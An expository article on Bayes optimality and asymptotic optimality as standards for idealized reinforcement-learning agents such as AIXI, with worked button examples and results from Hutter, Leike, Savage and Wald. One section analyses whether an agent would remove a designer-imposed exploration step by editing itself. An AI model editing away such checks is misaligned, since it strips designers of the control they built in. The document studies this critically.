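# Bayes optimality and asymptotic optimality as standards for idealized agents

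## Two ways to judge an agent that does not know its environment

Bayes optimality and asymptotic optimality are two standards for judging idealized agents, which have unlimited computing power but do not know at the start how their world works. An agent is Bayes-optimal if no other way of behaving has a higher expected reward, given the agent's initial beliefs about which world it is in. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, whichever possible world it is in, it eventually does as well as any agent could from the position it has reached.

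Both standards belong to the theory of general reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from reward in environments of almost any kind. Marcus Hutter began to develop the theory in 2000. Critics object that almost any behaviour is Bayes optimal given suitable initial beliefs, and that asymptotic optimality forces an agent to try everything, including actions it cannot undo.

### The setting

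The agent and the environment take turns. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t}$ is the record of all actions, observations and rewards before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ maps each history to the next action or to a probability for each possible action. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability of each observation and reward after each history and action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis that sets out much of this theory, uses the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets. The robot's observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether it has reached a goal.

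The next reward in such an environment may depend on the whole history, not just on the latest observation. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) mentions an environment that gives a reward of 1 only when the agent's latest action is the word "prime" or "composite" and correctly describes the current step number. A video game starts again after a failure, but other environments may contain traps, which are regions of low reward that the agent cannot leave.

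The model sharply separates the agent from its environment, and the two affect each other only through actions, observations and rewards. This is accurate for a chess program but less so for a robot whose computer is part of the world it acts in. Leike concedes that decision theory for such embedded agents is still underdeveloped.

Since rewards go on forever, their plain sum may be infinite. A discount function $\gamma$ removes the difficulty by giving the reward at step $k$ a weight $\gamma_k \geq 0$, with weights that have a finite total. Write $\Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \dots$ for the weight that remains from step $t$ on. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, given a history, is then the expected discounted future reward divided by the remaining weight:

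$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right].$$

The division keeps values between 0 and 1 at every step. Without it, the values of all policies would shrink towards zero over time, so every policy's value would trivially converge to the optimal value. The optimal value $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ is the highest value any policy can attain in $\nu$ from the history $h_{<t}$.

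How far ahead such an agent has to plan depends on how it discounts future rewards. The effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of steps after which at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining discount weight is left. Under geometric discounting, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$, the horizon is constant. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, the next 459 steps always account for 99 per cent of the weight. Under $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, and at step $t$ the agent needs the next $99t$ steps to cover 99 per cent. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) want to allow for growing horizons partly because humans generally become less short-sighted as they get older. The choice of discount function also determines whether some forms of asymptotic optimality are attainable.

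Finally, the agent needs a set of environments that it treats as possible, called the environment class $\mathcal{M}$. The theory assumes that the true environment, $\mu$, is in $\mathcal{M}$. This would be a strong assumption if $\mathcal{M}$ were small, but the central results take $\mathcal{M}$ to contain every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Leike considers the assumption weak in that case because current physical theories are computable and nothing suggests that the universe is not.

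### Why the best policy is too much to ask

If the agent had a full description of $\mu$, the obvious standard would be to follow a policy that attains $V^{*}_{\mu}$ after every history. With unlimited computing power, it could find such a policy by working through all possible futures. But the agent lacks this description, so it has to spend time learning which environment it is in, and while it does so it cannot follow the policy that would be best if it already knew.

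Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, shows that no single policy comes close to the best in every environment. In his example, the agent's first action is 0 or 1. In one environment, action 0 leads to reward 1 forever and action 1 to reward 0 forever, and in a second environment the reverse is true. Whichever action the agent takes first, it gets reward 0 forever in one of the two environments, and it could not have known which one it was in. An agent can also do badly when its mistakes are reversible. In another of Hutter's examples, exactly one of a very large number $N$ of actions gives reward 1 and all the others give 0, at every step. The agent can only try them one after another, so for any order of trying there is an environment in which it fails $N-1$ times before it succeeds.

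Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2017) remark in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* that it is not obvious what optimality should mean for an agent that does not know its environment. A policy that gains in one environment may lose in another, so comparing policies generally requires deciding how much the gain and the loss count. Bayes optimality does this by assigning weights to the environments, while asymptotic optimality avoids the weighing by ignoring early losses.

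### Bayes optimality

The agent begins with a prior $w$, which assigns each environment $\nu$ in the class a positive weight $w(\nu)$, and the weights add up to at most 1. Averaging the environments with these weights produces a single blended environment, the mixture:

$$\xi = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\nu.$$

As the history grows, Bayes' rule shifts the weights towards the environments that predicted it well. After history $h_{<t}$, the posterior weight of $\nu$ is

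$$w(\nu\mid h_{<t}) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(h_{<t})}{\xi(h_{<t})},$$

where $\nu(h_{<t})$ is the probability that $\nu$ gives to the observations and rewards in the history, given the actions in it. A policy $\pi$ is Bayes-optimal if, after every history, it attains the highest value in the mixture:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) = V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t}), \qquad\text{where}\qquad V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}).$$

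The agent calculates the value of each policy in every environment it considers possible, averages those values weighted by its current degrees of belief, and follows a policy with the highest average. Because each reward has the same weight $\gamma_k$ no matter when the agent evaluates it, a plan that was best at the start is still best when the time comes to carry it out.

AIXI is Hutter's idealized agent that is Bayes-optimal under a universal prior, which gives positive weight to every computable environment. Each environment $\nu$ has weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$. No computer can carry out the resulting calculation exactly.

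Bayes-optimal agents explore, because the averaging takes into account what an action may reveal, so an action that looks poor now can have a high expected value. They also learn, in a limited sense. Leike shows that while an agent follows any policy $\pi$, its estimate of the value of $\pi$ converges to the true value with probability 1, provided the true environment has positive weight. The theorem does not cover actions that the agent never takes. If the agent wrongly believes that another policy is worse, it may never try that policy and so never discover the mistake. Much of the disagreement between the two standards is over whether this is a defect or simply prudence.

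### Asymptotic optimality

The alternative is to compare the agent's policy with the best policy for the true environment, but only in the long run. *AIXIjs* (2017), a guide to a software demonstration of these agents, explains that no single deadline would suit all environments, because the time an agent needs to learn depends on the environment. Hutter's example with $N$ actions illustrates this, since for any deadline, $N$ can be made large enough that the agent cannot learn in time.

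Lattimore and Hutter introduced the names for two versions of the idea. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class $\mathcal{M}$ if, for every environment $\mu$ in $\mathcal{M}$,

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty,\ \text{with probability 1}.$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the same shortfall vanishes on average over time:

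$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\Big[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<k}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<k})\Big] \to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1}.$$

A third version averages over chance instead of over time. A policy is asymptotically optimal in mean if

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\Big] \to 0.$$

In each case, the histories are those that $\pi$ itself produces in $\mu$. The in-mean version means that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that $\pi$'s value is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best attainable value goes to zero.

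A gambling problem used by Cohen and colleagues separates the strong, in-mean and weak versions of asymptotic optimality. A machine has two levers, one of which pays 1 with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, and discounting is geometric. Suppose an agent always pulls the better lever except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It has a shortfall of at least $(1-\gamma)/3$ at each of these infinitely many steps, so it is not strongly asymptotically optimal. It is not asymptotically optimal in mean either, because the schedule is deterministic and the expected shortfall at those steps is therefore just as large. But the mistakes become so rare that the average shortfall over time goes to zero, so the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal. Now suppose that at each step $t$ an agent begins, with probability $1/t$, a run of a hundred pulls on the worse lever. It will almost surely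 begin infinitely many such runs, so it is not strongly asymptotically optimal. But the probability that it is in such a run at step $t$ goes to zero as $t$ grows, which is enough to make it asymptotically optimal in mean.

Lattimore and Hutter find the strong version natural and admit that the weak one looks more arbitrary. They defend the weak version because they believe an agent can learn an unknown world only if it is free to make serious errors for a vanishing fraction of its life. An agent that must keep checking whether something has changed will occasionally make errors by checking.

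In all three formulas, both values take the history $h_{<t}$ as their argument, so the agent is compared with the best policy starting from its current situation, not from the first step. If the agent has ruined its prospects, it has lowered $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$ along with its own value, and the difference between them may be zero. Cohen and colleagues write that an agent in a trap is "(finally) acting optimally". Lattimore and Hutter had already pointed out that an agent that actively walked into an inescapable "hell" would count as optimal there, and they thought this was an unavoidable consequence of learning in environments where mistakes can be irreversible.

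In 2003, Hutter sketched an early version of this standard, which counted wrong decisions along the agent's own history, and gave a reason for judging agents this way. When the first action decides everything, a comparison from the start counts all the reward the agent loses from then on, while a comparison along its own history counts only one wrong decision. Hutter thought the second was fairer, since one should not blame anybody too much for a single mistake made with too little information. But the count is just as low for an agent that had good reason to expect disaster. Regret includes the full loss because it measures lost reward from the first step, but no agent can guarantee low regret in environments with traps.

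### The button

A simple example shows how the two standards can conflict. At each step, an agent can "wait", which gives reward 0.5, or "press" a button. The button can be pressed only once, and after that the agent's actions have no effect. Starting immediately, pressing gives reward 1 per step forever in environment A and reward 0 per step forever in environment B. The class contains only A and B, and the agent's prior gives A probability $p$.

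For a Bayes-optimal agent, pressing now has expected value $p \times 1 + (1-p)\times 0 = p$, and waiting forever has value 0.5. Waiting for $n$ steps and then pressing has value $0.5 + (p-0.5)\gamma^{n}$ under geometric discounting. This always lies between the other two values, so delaying the press is never better than the better of those options. The agent therefore presses at once if $p$ exceeds 0.5, waits forever if $p$ is below 0.5, and may do either if $p$ is exactly 0.5. Waiting never changes the agent's beliefs, because A and B give the same reward for it. An agent that starts with $p = 0.49$ still has $p = 0.49$ after waiting a million steps.

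Asymptotic optimality does not depend on $p$. If an agent waits forever in A, the best attainable value is 1 at every step and the agent's is 0.5, so the shortfall stays at 0.5 and the agent fails all three versions. To be asymptotically optimal in A, an agent must eventually press. But a policy can respond only to the history, which is the same in A and B until the agent presses, so a policy that presses in A must also press in B. Randomizing does not help, because any fixed chance of never pressing would be a chance of a lasting shortfall in A. So an agent that is asymptotically optimal in A presses with probability 1 in both environments, even if $p$ is 0.01. After it presses in B, the best attainable value and its own value are both 0, so it is asymptotically optimal there too.

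The table compares three policies, with $\gamma = 0.99$. By "lasting shortfall" is meant the gap $V^{*}_{\mu} - V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ in the long run.

| Policy | Value from the first step in A | Value from the first step in B | Lasting shortfall in A | Lasting shortfall in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait forever | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Press at once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait 1,000 steps, then press | 0.50002 | 0.49998 | 0 | 0 |

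Only the last two policies are asymptotically optimal. Asymptotic optimality sets no deadline, so an agent with $p = 0.01$ can put off the press for a thousand steps, as in the third row. Rewards that far away are heavily discounted, so the plan lowers expected value at the first step by only about 0.00002. Delay still does not reconcile the two standards, because Bayes optimality applies after every history, including the one in which the thousand steps are over. At that point the agent would be giving up a value of 0.5 for something it values at 0.01.

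The example is so stark because the press is final. Suppose instead that the agent can press or wait at every step, and that each press gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The agent can now learn from one press which environment it is in. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 0.01$, pressing once and then taking the better action has expected value 0.50005, just above the 0.5 from waiting, so the Bayes-optimal agent tries the button too. With a still smaller $p$ it would not, and asymptotic optimality would still require the attempt, but an agent would lose at most one step's reward by making it.

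In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) observe that Bayesian agents can fail to be optimal even in a finite class of deterministic environments where every prior weight is positive. The waiting agent is an example. They propose an agent that assumes the most favourable environment consistent with its history and acts on that assumption until the evidence contradicts it. They prove that in any finite deterministic class, this agent acts optimally at every step after some point in time. When given the button, it assumes A and presses immediately. If the environment is B, the agent receives nothing from then on, but its behaviour is optimal after that first step.

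The example is only an illustration, since it has just two environments and no clues. In a richer class of environments, the agent might find a label on the button or watch somebody else press it. But it would still be under pressure to try what it has not tried, and Cohen and colleagues use this pressure to prove a theorem, for the class of all computable environments, about agents that end up destroyed or incapacitated.

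### In what sense one is subjective and the other objective

The literature calls Bayes optimality subjective and asymptotic optimality objective, in a narrow technical sense. The definition of Bayes optimality contains the prior $w$, so a policy is Bayes-optimal only under a particular prior. Two agents with $p = 0.49$ and $p = 0.51$ do opposite things when faced with the same button in the same environment, yet both are Bayes-optimal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) calls the standard "highly subjective", since some priors make a Bayes-optimal agent behave very badly when judged under other priors. This problem also affects AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard, but notes that it will not converge to the best behaviour under a bad universal prior.

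The definition of asymptotic optimality does not involve a prior. The policy has to succeed in every environment of the class, and whether it does is a mathematical fact that does not depend on anyone's beliefs. Leike concludes that, of the standards he reviews, only this one is both objective and nontrivial, meaning that some policies meet it and others do not. But he advises taking it "with a grain of salt" because of the traps, and leaves open which criterion is right.

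Asymptotic optimality is also less objective than it might seem, because it depends on the discount function and on the class $\mathcal{M}$. In the button example, an agent that waits forever is asymptotically optimal if $\mathcal{M}$ excludes A, but not if it includes A. Choosing which environments belong in $\mathcal{M}$ is a judgement about what is possible, much as choosing a prior is a judgement about what is likely. But membership has no degrees, so an environment in the class counts in full whether one would have given it a probability of one half or one in a trillion, and an environment outside it does not count at all.

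## The case for judging an agent by its own prior

People often judge a decision by what the decider could have known, not by how it turned out, and Bayes optimality applies the same standard to idealized agents. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate it with a game. A questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. After twelve notes, any sensible player has noticed the pattern and says yes again, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the more intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew.

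The example is persuasive because nearly everybody believes that a pattern that has held twelve times will probably hold again. A player with a strong suspicion about the number thirteen would have said no and been just as faithful to their own beliefs. We therefore need to defend both the claim that an agent should have a prior and maximize expected value under it, and the claim that it should have one prior rather than another. The classic arguments from decision theory address only the first claim.

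### Coherent preferences

Leonard Savage gave the best-known argument in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He considered a person who has to choose among acts without knowing the state of the world, where an act determines the consequence in each possible state. He assumed that the person can rank all acts, and that the ranking is transitive. He also assumed the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same consequences in some of the states, the choice between them should depend only on the other states. For example, if two policies for a robot differ only in what the robot does when a red light comes on, the choice between them should not depend on what happens when the light stays off.

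With some further assumptions, mostly technical, Savage proved that there is a probability distribution $P$ over states and a utility function $u$ over consequences such that, for any acts $f$ and $g$,

$$f \succ g \iff \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] > \mathbb{E}_P[u(g)],$$

where $f \succ g$ means that the person prefers $f$ to $g$. The distribution $P$ is unique, and $u$ is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. Savage did not assume any probabilities at the start. He derived them from the preferences, so an agent whose preferences are coherent in his sense acts as if it had a prior, whether or not it represents one explicitly.

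This applies to the agents discussed here if a state specifies how the world would respond to every possible sequence of actions. An act is then a policy, and its consequence is a stream of observations and rewards. The agent chooses a policy once, for its whole existence. Savage thought it ridiculous to ask a person to plan an entire life this way, but an agent with unlimited computing power can do it.

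The ranking assumption and the sure-thing principle carry over to an agent that acts forever, since neither depends on how long the consequences last. They also support updating on evidence. Once the agent has observed a history, the states that conflict with it no longer affect its preferences, and the agent ranks ways of continuing by their expected utility under the posterior distribution. Peter Fishburn later showed that Savage's assumptions imply that utility is bounded. A discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 meets this condition, but an undiscounted infinite sum does not.

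Other parts of the Bayes-optimal agent do not follow from Savage's theorem. He derived some utility function over consequences, but making it a discounted sum of rewards takes further assumptions. His probabilities need only be finitely additive, so they can be spread over infinitely many environments so that each has probability zero. The mixture $\xi$ needs a positive weight on every environment, which is a separate assumption. Savage also required the person to rank acts that nobody could carry out. In the button example, one such act is to press immediately in environment A and wait forever in environment B. No policy can do this because the two environments look the same until the press.

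The sure-thing principle has critics. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described bets in which many people prefer known odds to unknown ones, in a pattern that no single probability distribution can explain. Some decision theorists consider these preferences reasonable, but an agent with them would not be Bayes-optimal under any prior.

If its assumptions are accepted, the theorem does exclude some behaviour. For example, waiting 1,000 steps before making the one irreversible press is optimal only if the probability $p$ of environment A is exactly 0.5, and then every other delay is equally good. An agent that strictly prefers this plan is therefore not maximizing expected discounted reward under any value of $p$.

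### Undominated policies

Abraham Wald reached a similar conclusion in work collected in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), but he started from dominance between decision rules rather than from coherent preferences. In the terms used here, one policy dominates another if its value is at least as high in every environment of the class and higher in at least one. Wald proved that, under certain conditions, every undominated rule is either Bayes-optimal under some prior or a limit of rules that are.

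The reasoning is easiest to see with two environments, A and B. Plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its value in A and its value in B. An agent may toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies, so every point on the line between two attainable points is attainable too. If no policy dominates $\pi$, then no attainable point lies above and to the right of the point for $\pi$. One can therefore draw a straight line through that point with all the attainable points on it or below it. The line has the equation

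$$p\,V_A + (1-p)\,V_B = c$$

for some $p$ between 0 and 1, and so $\pi$ has the highest expected value for an agent that gives A probability $p$.

The version of the button that the agent can press repeatedly provides an example. Waiting gives 0.5 per step, and each press gives 1 in A and 0 in B. With $\gamma = 0.99$, three policies have these values from the first step:

| Policy | Value in A | Value in B |
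| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait forever | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Press once, then repeat whichever action pays more | 1 | 0.495 |
| Press forever, whatever happens | 1 | 0 |

The line through the first two points corresponds to $p \approx 0.0099$. Waiting forever is Bayes-optimal below that probability, and testing the button is Bayes-optimal above it. Testing dominates pressing forever, because it does equally well in A and much better in B. But pressing forever maximizes expected value from the first step if $p = 1$, since an agent certain of A expects to lose nothing by ignoring bad results. A Bayes-optimal policy is sure to be undominated only if the prior gives every environment a positive weight.

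Wald's conditions include a kind of continuity, meaning that the values of two policies converge as the policies agree for more steps. Discounting guarantees this for agents that act forever. Leike and Hutter note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that two policies that agree for the first $k$ steps can differ in value by at most $\Gamma_{k+1}/\Gamma_1$ in any environment, and this fraction shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. Continuity can fail when value depends only on the long run. With the irreversible button, an agent that waits $n$ steps and then presses has a long-run average reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, however large $n$ is. But an agent that never presses, the limit of these policies as $n$ grows, has an average of 0.5 in both. So Wald's argument applies to discounted value but does not automatically extend to standards that depend only on the limit.

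### What information is worth

Bayes-optimal agents explore when they expect the information to pay for itself, and the formula for the best attainable value in the mixture $\xi$ shows how they price it:

$$V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) = \max_{a}\ \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{o,r}\xi(o,r\mid h_{<t},a)\,\Big[\gamma_t\, r + \Gamma_{t+1}V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t}\,a\,o\,r)\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the immediate reward. The second is the value of the agent's position after it sees the result of its action and updates its beliefs. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter writes out the same calculation for an agent with a finite lifetime, alternating between maximizing over actions and averaging over what the agent might perceive. Each maximization can depend on the perceptions before it, so the agent plans to use whatever it learns.

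With the repeatable button and $p = 0.01$, the agent can decide whether to explore by comparing expected rewards, without a separate exploration rule. Pressing once has an expected immediate reward of 0.01, while waiting gives 0.5, so pressing loses 0.49 in expected immediate reward. With probability 0.01 the agent discovers that it is in A, and then receives an extra 0.5 at every later step. Under $\gamma = 0.99$ the later steps have a total weight of 99 relative to the present one, so the expected benefit is $0.01 \times 0.5 \times 99 = 0.495$. This slightly exceeds the loss, so the agent presses. If $\gamma$ were 0.98, the later steps would have a total weight of only 49 and the expected benefit would be 0.245, so the agent would not press.

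Pressing the irreversible button reveals the same fact, but the agent can no longer act on it, so the information is worth nothing to the agent. Suppose the agent can instead spend one step, with no reward, reading an accurate label that shows whether it is in A or B. At $p = 0.02$, pressing immediately has expected value 0.02, waiting forever has 0.5, and reading the label and then acting on it has $0.99 \times (0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.5) \approx 0.505$. The agent therefore explores by the safer route, reading the label, because that has the highest expected value, whereas a rule that required it to try each action would have made it press.

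There is also a general result about evidence that costs nothing. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. Choosing the best action separately for each possible finding must be at least as good, on average, as choosing one action for all of them. A theorem of Hutter has the same form:

$$V^{*}_{\xi} \le \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,V^{*}_{\nu}.$$

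The right-hand side is the expected value for an agent that will learn, before acting, which environment it is in. The gap between the two sides is therefore the value of this knowledge. For the irreversible button with $p = 0.01$, the gap is $0.505 - 0.5 = 0.005$.

The blog post *emergent exploration* adds that agents without an explicit model of the world could also learn to explore, for instance if their environment changes every episode and only agents that explore early find high rewards. In practice, designers also have a computational reason to use simpler exploration rules, since an exact Bayes-optimal policy can be far harder to compute than a method that samples a plausible environment and acts on it, but this reason does not apply to idealized agents.

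All these calculations use the agent's own probabilities, so an agent that underestimates what a test could gain may stop exploring too soon.

### Would an agent remove its own exploration step?

One remedy is to add an exploration step, a rule that sometimes makes the agent try an action whatever its expected value. The forum post *Musings on Exploration* argues against such rules. In a world with irreversible traps, an agent that explores forever will eventually suffer a catastrophe. Its examples are launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when close to the ground and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. The post also predicts that an agent with an exploration step would modify itself to remove it as it "grew up". The reason given is that, at any finite time, AIXI's own probability distribution gives a higher expected utility to following AIXI's policy than to following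 that policy with exploration added.

The comparison follows almost directly from the definition of Bayes optimality. If $\pi^{*}_{\xi}$ is the Bayes-optimal policy and $\pi^{\mathrm{ex}}$ is the same policy with an exploration step, then

$$V^{\pi^{*}_{\xi}}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) \ \ge\ V^{\pi^{\mathrm{ex}}}_{\xi}(h_{<t})$$

after every history, because no policy has a higher value in $\xi$ than $\pi^{*}_{\xi}$. The difference can be large. Give an agent with $p = 0.01$ the irreversible button and an exploration step that presses it with probability 0.01 at each step. Judged by the agent's own beliefs, its future is worth about 0.25 with the exploration step and 0.5 without it. It would give up a large part of its future reward to be rid of the rule.

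But the agent makes this judgement with its present prior, and a designer adds an exploration step because that prior may be wrong. An agent with absurd beliefs would remove the step as confidently as one with sensible beliefs. Suppose the designer gives A a probability of 0.6. By the designer's beliefs, the agent is worth about 0.55 with the exploration step and 0.5 without it, so the designer has good reason to stop the agent from removing it. General doubt about its prior would not give the agent a reason to keep the step, either. If it were unsure which prior to use, it would average the candidates into a single new prior, and the best policy under that prior would already include any exploration its doubts justified.

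So the argument shows that forced exploration is unstable in an agent that maximizes expected value and can edit itself, but not that the agent is right to remove it. The argument is still useful to designers, because a designer who believes that A has probability 0.6 can do better than adding random presses to an agent that believes 0.01. Giving the agent the designer's own prior would make it press at once, with an expected value of 0.6. But designers may suspect that a prior is bad without being able to write down a better one.

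The prediction about self-modification also requires an agent that knows it has an exploration step. The formula for $V^{*}_{\xi}$ assumes that the agent will choose the best action at every later step. An agent that used this formula, with random exploration added from outside, would never expect to explore, so it would see nothing to remove. AIXI's model also does not include the agent's own code among the things its actions can change. The LessWrong post *failures of an embodied aixi* considers connecting the output of AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limited time and program length, to its source code, and concludes that the result would no longer be AIXItl. A commenter there expects such an agent to perform very poorly, since it would begin without a good model of self-modification and would probably replace itself with something useless. The inequality above correctly compares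 two policies, but it does not predict what a self-editing AIXI would do.

Commenters on *Musings on Exploration* dispute the conclusion on other grounds. One doubts that an agent would remove exploration steps that it could recognize as useful. The commenter has in mind agents that choose by proving statements about their own actions. Once such an agent has proved that it will not take an action, it may be able to prove anything about what would happen if it did. A rule that forces exploration prevents this, so removing the rule could damage the agent's ability to compare its options. Bayes-optimal agents do not need the rule for this, because every environment in their class specifies what would happen after every action, including those they never take.

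Another commenter argues that whether a situation contains a trap depends on how one divides up one's uncertainty, which may be a better argument for the Bayesian standard. In a single hypothetical environment C, the irreversible button leads by pure chance to reward 1 forever with probability 0.01 and to reward 0 forever with probability 0.99. C makes the same predictions as a mixture of A and B with weights 0.01 and 0.99, so a Bayes-optimal agent waits in both cases. But an agent that waits forever is asymptotically optimal if the class contains only C, and not if it contains A and B. The commenter suggests that the real world might be like this, if events that quantum theory treats as random turned out to follow from a deeper deterministic theory. The class of all computable environments includes A, B and C, so redescribing the situation doesn't remove the requirement to press in that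 class.

### What was claimed for AIXI

The arguments so far apply to any prior, but Hutter made a stronger claim for AIXI. In his 2003 overview, he said he firmly believed that AIXI was universally optimal and that there were strong arguments for it being "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". One supporting theorem was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy dominates it.

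The proof is short and works for any Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^{*}_{\xi}$ whose prior gives every environment positive weight. Suppose that some policy $\pi$ did at least as well as $\pi^{*}_{\xi}$ in every environment and better in one. Multiply each value by the weight of its environment and add them up. Because the weights are all positive, the total for $\pi$ must be strictly larger:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi} = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu} \;>\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,V^{\pi^{*}_{\xi}}_{\nu} = V^{*}_{\xi}.$$

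But $V^{*}_{\xi}$ is the highest value any policy attains in $\xi$, so this is impossible. The proof holds whatever the environments are like.

Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition only. One might well accept a small loss in a few environments for a large gain in many others, and a Pareto-optimal policy could still leave room for such an exchange. He therefore proved that $\pi^{*}_{\xi}$ also has a property he called balanced Pareto optimality. For every rival policy $\pi$,

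$$\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\Big[V^{\pi^{*}_{\xi}}_{\nu} - V^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big] \ge 0.$$

A rival's weighted gains cannot exceed its weighted losses. If it loses in only one environment $\lambda$, its gain in another environment $\eta$ is at most that loss times $w(\lambda)/w(\eta)$. Under AIXI's weights of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, a rival that loses 0.0005 in a simple environment could thus gain up to about 0.5 in an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer. Whether this balance is fair depends on whether one accepts the weights. The inequality only restates that $\pi^{*}_{\xi}$ has the highest expected value under $w$, so it provides no independent reason to want a policy with that property.

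The same is true of the third claim, that AIXI has the highest possible intelligence. Legg and Hutter start from an informal idea of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and define the universal intelligence of a policy as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ contains the computable environments in which total reward never exceeds 1, so no discounting is needed. $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the expected total reward, and the weights are those of AIXI's prior. Legg and Hutter argue that the score ranks familiar systems sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails almost everywhere else. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward after which observations would score higher.

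They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits and gives 58. Both answers are consistent with the data, so choosing between them requires some other basis. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in many decision problems, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

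Even if one accepts the weights, AIXI gets the top score by definition. The sum $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the expected value of $\pi$ under the universal prior, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximizes this value. Legg and Hutter say the connection is no coincidence, since they derived the measure from an earlier ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. In the discounted version of the measure, a high score also guarantees little about what an agent does later on. Leike and Hutter point out that a policy could come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by memorizing AIXI's actions for a long enough initial period and then repeating a single action forever.

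### Every policy is Pareto optimal

In 2015 Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, including policies that ignore everything they observe. Pareto optimality in that class therefore does not count in an agent's favor. It had seemed to be an independent merit because its definition does not mention a prior.

They argue by contradiction. Suppose that a rival policy $\tilde{\pi}$ dominates $\pi$. The two must behave differently somewhere, so there is a history $h'$, which both can reach, after which $\pi$ takes one action and $\tilde{\pi}$ takes another. Let this happen at step $k$. Now construct an environment that produces the observations and rewards in $h'$ for the first $k-1$ steps, whatever the agent does. At step $k$ it checks the agent's action. If the action is the one $\pi$ takes, the reward is 1 forever, and otherwise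 the reward is 0 forever. The two policies earn the same until step $k$, and from then on $\pi$ earns everything and its rival nothing, so

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} - V^{\tilde{\pi}}_{\mu} = \frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_1} > 0.$$

The rival is therefore worse than $\pi$ in at least one environment, so it does not dominate $\pi$. The constructed environment is always in the class, even if $\pi$ is not computable, because a program for the environment needs to store only one finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments" and note that each has only finitely many internal states, so the result also holds in much smaller classes.

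Adding a buddy environment can easily stop a foolish policy from being dominated. One such policy is to press the repeatable button forever. If the class contains only A and B, testing the button once and giving up after a bad result dominates this policy. Suppose the class also contains an environment in which the first press gives 0, as in B, but a second press immediately afterwards leads to reward 1 forever and anything else leads to reward 0 forever. In this environment, pressing forever has value 0.99 and giving up after one bad result has value 0, so neither policy dominates the other any longer. This holds however far-fetched the new environment is, because dominance does not depend on how likely each environment is.

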